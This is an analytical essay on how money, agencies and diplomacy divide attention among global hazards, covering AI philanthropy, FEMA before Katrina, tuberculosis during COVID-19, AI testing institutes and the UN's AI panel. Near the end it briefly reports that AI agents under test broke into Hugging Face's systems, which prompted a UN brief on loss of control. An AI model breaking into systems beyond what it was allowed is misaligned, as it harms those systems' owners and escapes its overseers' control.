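The growth of AI companies could increase the total money available for all these causes. The companies' founders, employees and foundations own shares worth far more than the world gives to climate mitigation in a year, and many of them have promised to give away most of the proceeds. But such promises can take decades to turn into grants.

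| Source | Value on paper | Committed or paid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | About $130 billion, or over $220 billion at a later valuation | Nearly $200 million paid by September 2026 |
| Anthropic's fund of 5% of its shares | About $70 billion to $80 billion | $200 million committed |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | About $23 billion, plus $53 billion from the company | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |

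The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, the stake would be worth over $220 billion. Manifund quotes a report that by late September 2026 the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The amount paid out is less than 0.2% of the stake, even at the lower valuation.

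Only some of that concerns global hazards. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers AI safety along with biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. By November it still hadn't published a list of the grants. It had publicly named three members of its AI resilience team, which it described as small. A foundation needs far longer to find people who can judge AI safety proposals than to acquire $100 billion in shares.

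Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It had announced that 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million of them, would go to a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $70 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports a TechCrunch estimate that they would be worth $80 billion at $95. In October, Olson had calculated $100 billion, assuming the company would reach a valuation of $2 trillion. All three figures are for the same shares at different prices, so the difference between them is not money the fund can spend.

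The fund's first commitment, $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on workers, isn't for a global catastrophic risk. Anthropic says that much of its safety research will stay inside the company, and it hasn't promised any share of the fund to AI governance. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it has freedom in how it spends but, unlike American private foundations, no legal minimum that it must pay out each year.

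Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites a widely shared estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. A tenth of that would be twice what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. In the same report, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

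If the money arrives, it is unlikely to reach all hazards equally. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that it would go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism. The charities in KSL's report that were preparing for a windfall worked on extreme poverty and animal welfare, not climate change. Climate groups' share of philanthropy might therefore fall even if their funding does not. Similarly, climate hearings in the invented legislature became a smaller share of the total even though their number rose.

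All the causes that depend on these donors would also be vulnerable to a downturn in one industry. Nuclear policy lost about $10 million a year in planned grants when one cryptocurrency company failed. A crash in AI shares could do far more damage, and AI governance would probably lose more than climate policy, whose money comes from many older foundations. The same crash might also persuade governments that the industry needed less oversight.

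### Can this money pay for independent oversight?

Funders whose money comes from AI companies have a conflict of interest that climate foundations don't usually have. Suppose that Anthropic's fund holds shares worth $75 billion and that a strict new law would lower their price by a tenth. The law would cost the fund $7.5 billion, more than foundations gave to climate mitigation in 2024. That would give the fund's managers a reason to dislike the law and discourage think tanks that hoped for a grant from proposing such a law.

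Small grants can create dependence too. Fortune (2026) describes Claude Corps, an Anthropic programme that pays fellows to work at nonprofits. It also offers at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, plus free credits for Claude, the company's AI system. A charity that has organised its work around Claude may hesitate to campaign for tighter limits on it.

Some funders have tried to stay independent of AI companies. Astralis Foundation, which supports AI governance in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its grants for AI policy would not depend on those companies' success. This policy moves money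 from AI to global health. The malaria charity reports that Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027.

Governments have been less strict. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a research fund of over £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropists have contributed to it. Manifund couldn't list how much each gave because nobody has published the amounts.

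Anthropic has said that its fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving. This limits the company's influence, but it also rules out some of the work that AI governance needs most. If opposition to binding rules held back federal legislation in 2026 more than inattention did, a fund that can pay for research but not lobbying would leave the main obstacle in place.

Defenders of such money can point out that donors don't always protect the industries that made their fortunes. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose wealth goes back to Standard Oil, supports climate campaigns and announced in 2014 that it would sell its fossil fuel investments. But those donors were the founder's descendants, acting more than a century after he entered the oil business. AI governance needs critics while the founders are still running the companies. Researchers could test the objection by comparing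 the proposals of groups that take AI companies' money with those of similar groups that don't, before and after the first grant. Most of the new grants are too recent for such a study.

### What happened to public budgets

Governments spend much more than philanthropists on global hazards, and some of their budgets have been shrinking. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), from the American environmental group NRDC, reports that rich countries' development aid fell by 8.5% in 2024 and by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record. The United States accounted for 70% of the 2025 fall. If aid falls by a further 6.9% in 2026, as projected, it will be about a third below its 2023 level.

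NRDC attributes the pressure on these budgets to the pandemic, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, deficits and the cost of living. It doesn't mention AI, and the amounts make AI an implausible cause. In May 2026 the British government halved its £1.6 billion pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. The £800 million it withdrew is about 30 times the AI Security Institute's research fund, even counting private contributions. Some of the savings could have gone to AI, but most must have gone elsewhere.

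Public climate finance from developed to developing countries fell for the first time in 2024, but by much less than aid as a whole. It dropped about 3%, from $109.9 billion in 2023 to $106.2 billion. Many governments had tried to protect climate spending within their shrinking aid budgets. Development banks, which can lend more without asking governments for new money every year, raised their climate finance for low- and middle-income countries by 21% in 2025, to a record $103 billion. Total climate finance for 2025 isn't yet known.

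The clearest competition within these budgets was among environmental problems. The Global Environment Facility pays for work on biodiversity, pollution and climate change under several treaties. In April 2026 donor countries pledged it $3.9 billion for its next four years, the least in 20 years. The facility also cut climate change's share of the budget from 16% to 9%, which left a larger share for other environmental problems.

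Political opposition has also affected climate funding in ways that resemble competition between hazards. In June 2026 the World Bank dropped its target of devoting 45% of its finance to projects with climate benefits because of pressure from the Trump administration, not because another hazard needed the money. The bank kept separate climate targets for its main institutions because other member countries resisted further cuts to its climate commitments.

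AI governance is therefore more likely to compete for public money within a ministry or agency than across a national budget. A science department that funds both climate models and tests of AI systems from one research budget has to decide how much each gets, whereas a treasury that cuts aid to pay for defence isn't choosing between climate change and AI. In the best-known case of hazards competing within one budget, terrorism took a larger share of American emergency preparedness grants after the attacks of 2001, although the grants were meant to cover many hazards.

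## What happens when one agency must handle several hazards?

A government that gives each hazard its own agency must pay for several sets of plans, control rooms and specialists. A single agency for all hazards costs less, but its leaders can move people and money from a hazard that seems distant to one that seems urgent. The best-documented example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads disaster relief in the United States. In 2003 it became part of a department created to fight terrorism, and in 2005 it had to respond to Hurricane Katrina.

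### Why FEMA prepared for everything

Before 1979, more than 15 federal agencies shared responsibility for disasters, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. They responded poorly to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island that year, and President Carter combined their work in FEMA. The new agency took an all-hazards approach, using one set of plans and organizations to prepare for many kinds of emergency. A mayor has to evacuate people, find them beds and keep the radios working whether the emergency is a flood or a bombing.

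Different hazards require many of the same capabilities. In 2005 the federal government listed 36 capabilities that police, firefighters, medics and other first responders needed for major emergencies. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 30 of the 36 were much the same for terrorist attacks as for natural disasters and accidents. The biggest differences were in prevention, which is sometimes possible for a bombing but not for a hurricane.

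An agency that handles all hazards can still perform badly. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, outside reviewers called FEMA "a patient in triage" and said that Congress should consider abolishing it if it couldn't be reformed. President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run the emergency office in Arkansas, and within a few years other studies described FEMA as a model. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's later inquiry into Katrina, recounts this history. Competition from terrorism doesn't explain the failure or the recovery, because FEMA was independent throughout and terrorism was only one of many hazards in its plans.

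### Grants, exercises and staff after 2001

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 merged 22 agencies, including FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security. President Bush had wanted FEMA to run preparedness for both terrorism and other disasters. Congress instead gave terrorism preparedness to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department, and left FEMA to prepare for other disasters, as the Heritage Foundation explains. The department's first secretary, Tom Ridge, then moved most of the preparedness grants to that office. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, objected that this could make the response to disasters "ineffective and uncoordinated". FEMA still had to respond to disasters after losing much of its say in how states prepared for them.

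In fiscal year 2005, almost three-quarters of the money Congress gave the department for first responders went to three programmes explicitly focused on terrorism.

| Grants to first responders | Fiscal year 2005 | Proposed for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism programmes | About $2.4 billion | About $2.6 billion |
| All-hazards programmes | About $960 million | About $720 million |

According to GAO, the all-hazards programmes had also grown substantially since 2001, but more slowly than the terrorism programmes. The largest terrorism programme had increased tenfold, from $109 million to almost $1.1 billion, and another terrorism programme, for big cities, had grown from $21 million to $885 million. Up to 2005, terrorism therefore took a larger share of the grants without reducing the amount for other hazards, and Congress would probably not have provided most of the new money without the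 attacks of 2001. The proposal for 2006 looks more like crowding out, because it would have raised terrorism funding slightly and cut the all-hazards programmes by a quarter, mainly by reducing grants to fire departments.

Exercises are a clearer case, because emergency managers have only so many days for them. Alabama held or joined about 50 a year, and its officials said that federal rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism, although hurricanes hit the state regularly. These exercises still gave some preparation for other hazards, since a rehearsal for a chemical attack can also test an evacuation plan. Some officials treated the weapon as little more than a pretext, but they still did not think the balance between terrorism and other hazards was right. When GAO's auditors asked whether the department's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, 31 of the 39 first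 responder departments that answered said no. The auditors hadn't chosen the departments at random, so the proportion might be different elsewhere.

FEMA also lost experienced people, though not to counterterrorism as far as the records show. A House select committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), found that about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant when Katrina struck. Eight of its ten regions had acting directors, and the heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003. The committee blamed retirements and poor job satisfaction. Other parts of the Department of Homeland Security did take 448 FEMA positions in 2003, but 200 went to the inspector general's office and most of the rest to a fund for shared services. Emergency managers said that the focus on terrorism had damaged morale, which may have led some people to leave sooner.

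FEMA's national response teams, which set up a command post with state officials after a disaster, trained more often for a while after the 2001 attacks. Then the funding stopped, and teams that had once had 125 members or more shrank to about 25. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field officers warned Brown in a memo that the teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment".

### How much did terrorism have to do with Katrina?

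Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Levees failed, most of New Orleans flooded, and more than 1,000 people died. FEMA had too few trained staff, so it filled some posts with Forest Service employees and firefighters from other cities. The Homeland Security department's inspector general concluded that a focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the aftermath, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006). Congressional inquiries found many other causes.

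Federal and city decisions both contributed to the shortage of rescue boats. Terry Ebbert, New Orleans's homeland security director, had asked to spend federal grant money on cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues, but federal officials refused. The Senate inquiry found in *Hurricane Katrina* that the city had also repeatedly refused its fire and police departments money for boats. When the storm came, the firefighters had none and the police had five. If either government had agreed, more people could have got off their roofs sooner.

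FEMA was badly led. Before he joined the agency, Brown had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association, and almost nobody in his front office had managed an emergency before. The Senate committee called him insubordinate and unqualified. State and local governments also failed. Louisiana had underfunded its emergency office, and the mayor of New Orleans did not order an evacuation until the day before the storm. The board in charge of the city's levees had been spending its time on casinos, restaurants and a karate club, and no reorganisation in Washington would have kept the levees from failing.

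The Coast Guard is the most useful comparison, because it had also moved into the new department in 2003. It rescued more than 33,000 of the roughly 60,000 people saved, so belonging to a department preoccupied with terrorism didn't make failure certain. But the 2002 Act required the department to keep the Coast Guard's functions and capabilities intact. FEMA had no such protection, and the department's leaders could take its grants away.

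The Senate committee found no evidence that putting FEMA in the department was itself a problem, but it called separating preparedness from response a mistake. That seems right, with two qualifications. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, removed the last of FEMA's preparedness work only in October 2005, after the storm, so that step can't have contributed. The committee also found that FEMA had "never been prepared" for a disaster of that size, so an independent FEMA would probably have struggled too. The shift to terrorism made a bad response worse, but nobody can say by how much.

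The damage from such a shift can take years to appear. FEMA handled a series of hurricanes in the south-east fairly well in September 2004. The following April, Dave Liebersbach, who led the association of state emergency managers, told Congress that programmes from before the reorganisation deserved the credit, and that FEMA would fail at the same task five years later if nothing changed. Until Hurricane Katrina struck four months after his testimony, anyone who judged FEMA by its latest results would have thought it could manage both hazards.

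### What the 2006 reform changed

By May 2006 members of Congress had introduced 11 bills on FEMA's place in the Department of Homeland Security, and eight of them would have made the agency independent again, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). In *Additional Views*, Akaka, Lautenberg and Pryor dissented from the Senate committee's report because they also wanted FEMA to be independent. The majority replied that a separate FEMA would lose easy access to the department's other resources, and that states would have to use one system for storms and another for terrorist attacks.

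Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security, but the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 returned preparedness and the grants to FEMA and required its head to have experience of emergency management. It also barred the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's duties, much as the earlier law had protected the Coast Guard. The reform made it harder to take away FEMA's work on natural disasters, but it did not put them on an equal footing with terrorism, which was still the stated purpose of the largest grant programmes.

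The argument has since reopened. In March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to propose policies that would move away from the all-hazards approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) describes a bill that would make FEMA independent of the Department of Homeland Security and remove "acts of terrorism" from the agency's mission. A House committee approved the bill 57 to 3 in September 2025, but it had not become law by July 2026. Trump's review council reported in May 2026 and disagreed with the bill about FEMA's relationship to the department.

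### When COVID-19 took over tuberculosis clinics

In a pandemic, health agencies can reassign staff and laboratories from one hazard to another much faster than a legislature can move grants. Tuberculosis programmes were especially exposed to losing staff and equipment to the COVID-19 response, because they already had the lung infection specialists, contact tracers and genetic testing machines it required. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported in 2020 that 85 countries had reassigned tuberculosis staff to the pandemic. In 43 countries, health services were using their GeneXpert machines, which can diagnose tuberculosis in about two hours, to test for COVID-19 instead.

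The number of people newly diagnosed with tuberculosis fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020, with no sign that the disease had become that much rarer. People who weren't diagnosed went without treatment and could infect others, and WHO later estimated that the disruption caused almost half a million additional deaths between 2020 and 2022. Diagnoses fell partly because staff and machines had been borrowed for the COVID-19 response, and partly because lockdowns and fear of infection kept patients away from clinics.

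Other diseases did better where the work didn't depend on the same people and machines. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for much of the care for these diseases in poorer countries. In the countries it supports, HIV tests fell by 22% in 2020, but the number of people on HIV treatment rose by about 9%. Clinics could give existing patients several months of pills at once, but they couldn't test people who never came in. Malaria deaths rose from 558,000 to 627,000 in WHO's first estimates, and WHO attributed about two thirds of the increase to disruption. It had feared a much larger increase, but most campaigns to distribute bed nets went ahead.

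The recovery was uneven. Tuberculosis diagnoses reached 7.5 million in 2022 and 8.2 million in 2023, the most since WHO began counting in 1995, partly because clinics were finding people they had missed. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, more than before the pandemic, although drug resistance, wars and population growth also contributed. Some of the pandemic money later helped fight other diseases. The Global Fund gave countries more than $4 billion for COVID-19, and the laboratories and oxygen equipment bought with that money can also serve tuberculosis patients.

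FEMA's supporters argued for a shared agency mainly on the grounds that hazards overlap. The pandemic showed a drawback of that overlap, which is that an emergency can more easily draw nurses and machines away from their existing work when they are easy to switch to another hazard.

### National plans that include AI

In December 2022, Congress asked the US government to consider global catastrophes together by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. It gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, whose predecessors had disagreed badly before Katrina. An earlier version would have created an interagency committee, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. Under the final text, the two officials only have to coordinate with senior people from other parts of government, such as the energy, health and defence departments.

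The text, now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It limits "existential risk" to human extinction, a narrower definition than Ord's. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden, severe changes to the climate. It includes AI only implicitly, as one of the "emerging technologies" that people might misuse or accidentally lose control of.

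The two officials had to give Congress a report within a year and must produce another every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, separate estimates for the most worrying threats where feasible, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise in the next ten years. The officials must also add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The final Act includes an exercise to test that strategy, as did an earlier version of the bill in the Congressional Record (2022).

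RAND, which runs a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security, published the assessment in October 2024, ten months after the report was due. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues compared six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. They assessed how likely each was, what harm it might do, how good the evidence was and how the risk might change over the next decade. The harms they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems and damage to the stability of societies.

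Comparing the hazards on one scale proved very hard. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from the traces of past eruptions, but no such record exists for AI. The researchers expected human activity to increase the overall risk in the coming decade, but expected no increase in the risks from volcanoes and asteroids. They treated AI both as a hazard of its own and as something that could make nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers worse. That second role gives officials who work on other hazards a reason to pay attention to AI. But it could also lead them to see AI as only a complication of those hazards, leaving nobody in charge of the risks AI poses on its own.

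Little seems to have followed by late 2026. Neither the annexes to the emergency plans nor any exercise based on them appears to be public. FEMA, which would have to do much of the work, has been arguing for its own survival since January 2025. The law also gives nobody any power over AI developers, and its next report isn't due until 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI. Congress passed the Act about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and a review once a decade would have missed almost everything that has happened in AI since.

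Britain has a more regular process. Its government publishes a National Risk Register, which scores each acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, for likelihood and impact. Officials use a reasonable worst case to decide what capabilities the country needs. They look only two years ahead for attacks and five for accidents and natural events. The 2023 register put AI among the "chronic" risks, which develop slowly and received no scores. It mentioned disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as possible harms.

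Climate change, like AI, was a chronic risk, but heatwaves and floods had separate scores. AI has fewer such events associated with it. The register includes cyberattacks whether or not the attacker used AI, so planners may prepare for them without learning anything about AI. The 2025 register covered only acute risks, and that July the government moved the chronic ones to a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. This gives slow hazards more room and stops them from competing with floods for space. But emergency planners use the scored register most directly, and neither document has led to binding rules for AI developers.

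### What AI testers gain from security agencies

The British and American bodies that test advanced AI models are small, and they depend on other agencies for much of what they need to know. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one. Most of them work for governments and can't publish what they know. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of biological weapons and the most damaging cyberattacks.

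| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, with £240 million planned in the 2025 spending review | Up to $10 million in 2024, and about the same for 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Probably a few dozen |
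| Stated priorities | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and foreign AI systems |

Shared expertise and facilities matter more to the American centre because it has so few of its own. In November 2024 its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, set up a task force with the defence, energy, health and homeland security departments, which gave it access to ten national laboratories. Its budget of ten million dollars a year could not have paid for that expertise. The British institute has a larger team but still works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory. For the risks these agencies already understand, AI governance has gained far more than it has lost from sharing, because a new body that had to train its own weapons scientists would have taken years to run a useful test.

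Agencies that test AI for several hazards leave others out. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In June 2025 the American government removed "safety" from its own institute's name and told the institute to assess rival countries' AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. One of the American institute's first large evaluations after that compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones.

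Security agencies may not be responsible for these changes. Both came soon after new governments took office with their own ideas about AI, and the Trump administration would probably have dropped bias from the American institute's remit even if the institute had had no contact with weapons scientists. In Britain, security work has not displaced everything else. The British institute studies whether AI systems could escape human control, which no older security agency does, and its research fund pays for work on keeping such systems aligned with human intentions. Work on present harms shrank more, because hiring discrimination and unfair loan decisions have little in common with the work of weapons laboratories.

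Experts borrowed from another agency can also be called back. During a serious cyberattack, the National Cyber Security Centre would want all its specialists working on the response, and tests of new AI models might have to wait. Tuberculosis programmes lost even their own staff in 2020, and AI testers have a weaker claim to people employed by another agency. A two-month delay would do little harm to a study of fraud but would be serious if a developer was about to release a dangerous model.

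### When a shared agency protects a less urgent hazard

Overlap between the hazards is necessary, but the people who run the grants must also let local officials use the money for both. Thirty of 36 capabilities served both storms and terrorism, yet New Orleans still couldn't buy boats. The department's defenders pointed out that its grants had bought over $1 billion of equipment with more than one use in fiscal year 2004. Most of that money went on radio systems, which would help in almost any disaster, but $140 million went on chemical protection suits, which do little in a flood. An AI office should likewise check whether its shared work helps with more than one hazard. A secure laboratory for testing models may help with both cyberattacks and loss of control, while an expert on nerve agents helps with only one kind of misuse.

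The less urgent hazard also needs some resources that the agency's leaders can't reassign to other hazards. After 2001, Congress reserved money for terrorism, which already had the most attention and least needed the protection. The legal protection that the Coast Guard had in 2003, and that FEMA got only after Katrina, is a better model. For AI, a law could guarantee a minimum number of permanent testers, which neither Britain nor the United States had done by late 2026. The guarantee has to cover only the people without whom the work would stop. If it covered everyone, it would defeat the purpose of sharing staff, since an agency that can't reassign anybody is no better in an emergency than several separate ones.

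Spare staff and equipment make conflicts between hazards less common. If health services had owned twice as many GeneXpert machines in 2020, they could have tested for both tuberculosis and COVID-19. But finance ministries dislike paying for idle machines, and idle AI specialists are even harder to keep because companies pay them much more. An agency could instead agree in advance who will replace borrowed staff, as fire departments do when they cover for one another.

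Finally, someone outside the agency has to check the neglected work before a disaster happens, and has to be able to force a change. FEMA's field officers, the state emergency managers and Brown himself all gave warnings before Katrina, but the department could ignore them. Tuberculosis programmes at least had a yearly count of diagnoses, which showed the damage within months and gave donors a reason to pay for the recovery. AI testing has no equivalent count, so if a testing body spent a year on cyberattacks and neglected everything else, the public would have no easy way to find out.

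## Can international bodies take on AI while dealing with other hazards?

International bodies have few staff to move from one hazard to another, as a national agency can, because most of their work happens in meetings between government officials. A government with only a handful of diplomats has to miss some of these meetings. Meetings on AI were added after climate change, nuclear weapons and infectious disease had already filled much of the calendar.

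### Treaty congestion

In 1993 the American legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss wrote that governments had concluded so many environmental agreements that they were struggling to keep up with them, a side effect of success that she called treaty congestion. A typical negotiation took four or five sessions of one or two weeks each, spread over 18 months to two years. The talks on the 1992 climate convention took six two-week sessions in less than 16 months, while more than half a dozen other environmental negotiations were going on at about the same time. Many developing countries couldn't send full teams, and some couldn't send anyone to certain sessions.

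After a treaty is signed, it usually has its own secretariat, meetings, scientific advisers and reporting rules, and these take up the time of the same few officials at home who handle the other treaties. Brown Weiss thought that even rich countries with large bureaucracies were showing signs of strain. The agreements could suffer too, because negotiators copied wording that their governments had already cleared for an earlier treaty, even where it didn't suit the new subject. She wanted governments to keep making agreements but coordinate them better.

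Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam (2009), in *Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, found that ten leading agreements together involved about 115 meeting days and 185 decisions a year, counting only the most important meetings. An official who covered all ten alone would spend about half of her working year in meetings, before any travel or preparation, and would have three or four new decisions to absorb every week.

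The budgets of the ten secretariats rose from $8.18 million in 1992 to $75.83 million in 2007, roughly a sixfold increase after inflation, but the numbers of meeting days and decisions levelled off. Governments may have run out of days they were willing to give, as Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of carrying capacity would predict, since a larger budget doesn't add time to the year. Or they may have finished most of the basic rules by then and had less left to decide.

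Delegations to climate conferences grew much faster than the number of countries attending. Heike Schroeder and colleagues counted 757 government delegates from 170 countries at the first conference in 1995, and 10,591 from 194 countries at the Copenhagen conference in 2009. The average delegation grew from four or five people to about 55. Five delegates were typical in 1995, but a country that could afford only five in 2009 couldn't follow most of the parallel sessions.

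Small states reach the limit first because they have as many meetings to attend as large ones. One way to save work is to share a speaker. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records a General Assembly session on AI that June, at which Saint Kitts and Nevis spoke for all 14 members of the Caribbean Community. A group had five minutes and a single country three, so the 14 states used five minutes instead of a possible 42. But a joint statement can include only what every member accepts.

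The Caribbean statement connected AI with disasters, a hazard these states know well, by describing proposals to use it for early warnings and for drones that assess the damage. For an island ministry that already has a climate team, this may be the easiest way to start working on AI, but it is less likely to produce an official who can question a developer about loss of control.

The number of AI initiatives has also begun to strain countries' ability to take part. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. A shortage of diplomats is only part of the reason, since several of the initiatives were groups of rich countries that hadn't invited the others.

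### The year without a climate conference

A crowded agenda wears down international bodies' capacity slowly, but the COVID-19 pandemic pushed other hazards off the diplomatic calendar within weeks. On 1 April 2020 the organisers of COP26, the UN climate conference due to open in Glasgow that November, postponed it by a year. By then the Scottish government was turning the venue into an emergency hospital. Governments also put off a major conference on biodiversity and the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took place more than two years late.

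Climate negotiators tried to continue online, meeting by video for three weeks in mid-2021. Some delegates joined in the middle of the night or over poor connections, and they took no formal decisions. Governments had failed to agree on rules for international carbon markets in 2018 and 2019, and did not settle them until the Glasgow summit. Countries were also due to submit new climate pledges in 2020. Only about 75 did so by the end of the year, though some of the others might have been late even without the pandemic.

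Postponing COP26 had one large benefit. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, five days before the conference was due to open, and rejoined the following February under President Biden. If the conference had met on time, the American delegation would have represented an outgoing president who rejected the agreement. The postponement therefore clearly shows that one hazard can displace meetings about another, but it is much weaker evidence that climate policy ended up worse.

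AI diplomacy has less time to spare. The UN's AI panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, after a year's delay, negotiators would be dealing with systems that could handle tasks three to eight times as long.

### What the UN has set up for AI

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research and publish one report a year, along with shorter briefs when they see a need. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Both bodies deal only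 with non-military AI, and neither can make rules.

The Dialogue's format suits a crowded calendar. It lasts at most two days and takes place beside conferences that many delegates attend anyway, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Two days is less than 2% of the 115 days that the ten environmental agreements used each year, so the Dialogue can hardly have displaced climate diplomacy.

The panel's staffing is just as modest. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", which meant without new money from the regular budget. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people in the panel's secretariat. Nine of them were rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, including the human rights office and the peacekeeping department. Their work on AI takes time from their offices'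 other work, and those offices may want them back, as with the experts that national testing bodies borrow.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder finances, provided money or in-kind help to the panel. The secretariat said the panel couldn't have done its work without them, but the report doesn't give the amounts. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings because three days together in Madrid had helped so much in finishing the report.

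The panel first met on 3 March 2026, held over 60 online meetings, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers farming, schools, jobs and children's safety as well as the dangers of advanced AI. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Ressa told the Assembly that reaching agreement among 40 people had made the text more moderate, so governments should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The first full annual report is due in 2027.

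In September the panel issued its first brief. It covered an incident two months earlier in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as world leaders gathered in New York. In June the European Union had suggested nine subjects for briefs, including the environment, education and jobs. Loss of control wasn't on the list, but the panel evidently took it first because of the incident, much as Downs and Kingdon would have expected.

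The Dialogue has produced less. It held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the resolution required only a summary by the co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador. The co-chairs of the 2027 session have the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

### New bodies in a UN short of cash

The Assembly gave the UN this extra work while the organisation was running out of money. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts*. The Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reports that the unpaid amount had reached about $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026, and that the UN had started the year without cash reserves. In July the UN's controller said the money for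 daily operations would last only until the end of August unless members paid more.

A budget rule from the 1950s made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, including money they had never paid in. In March the Assembly's budget committee met for five weeks without agreeing on a remedy. At the end of June the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash to back it. The change meant the UN would not have to return $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), however, the controller compared it to keeping a damaged boat afloat until it reaches the coast. He expected the United States, the largest debtor, to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of the year.

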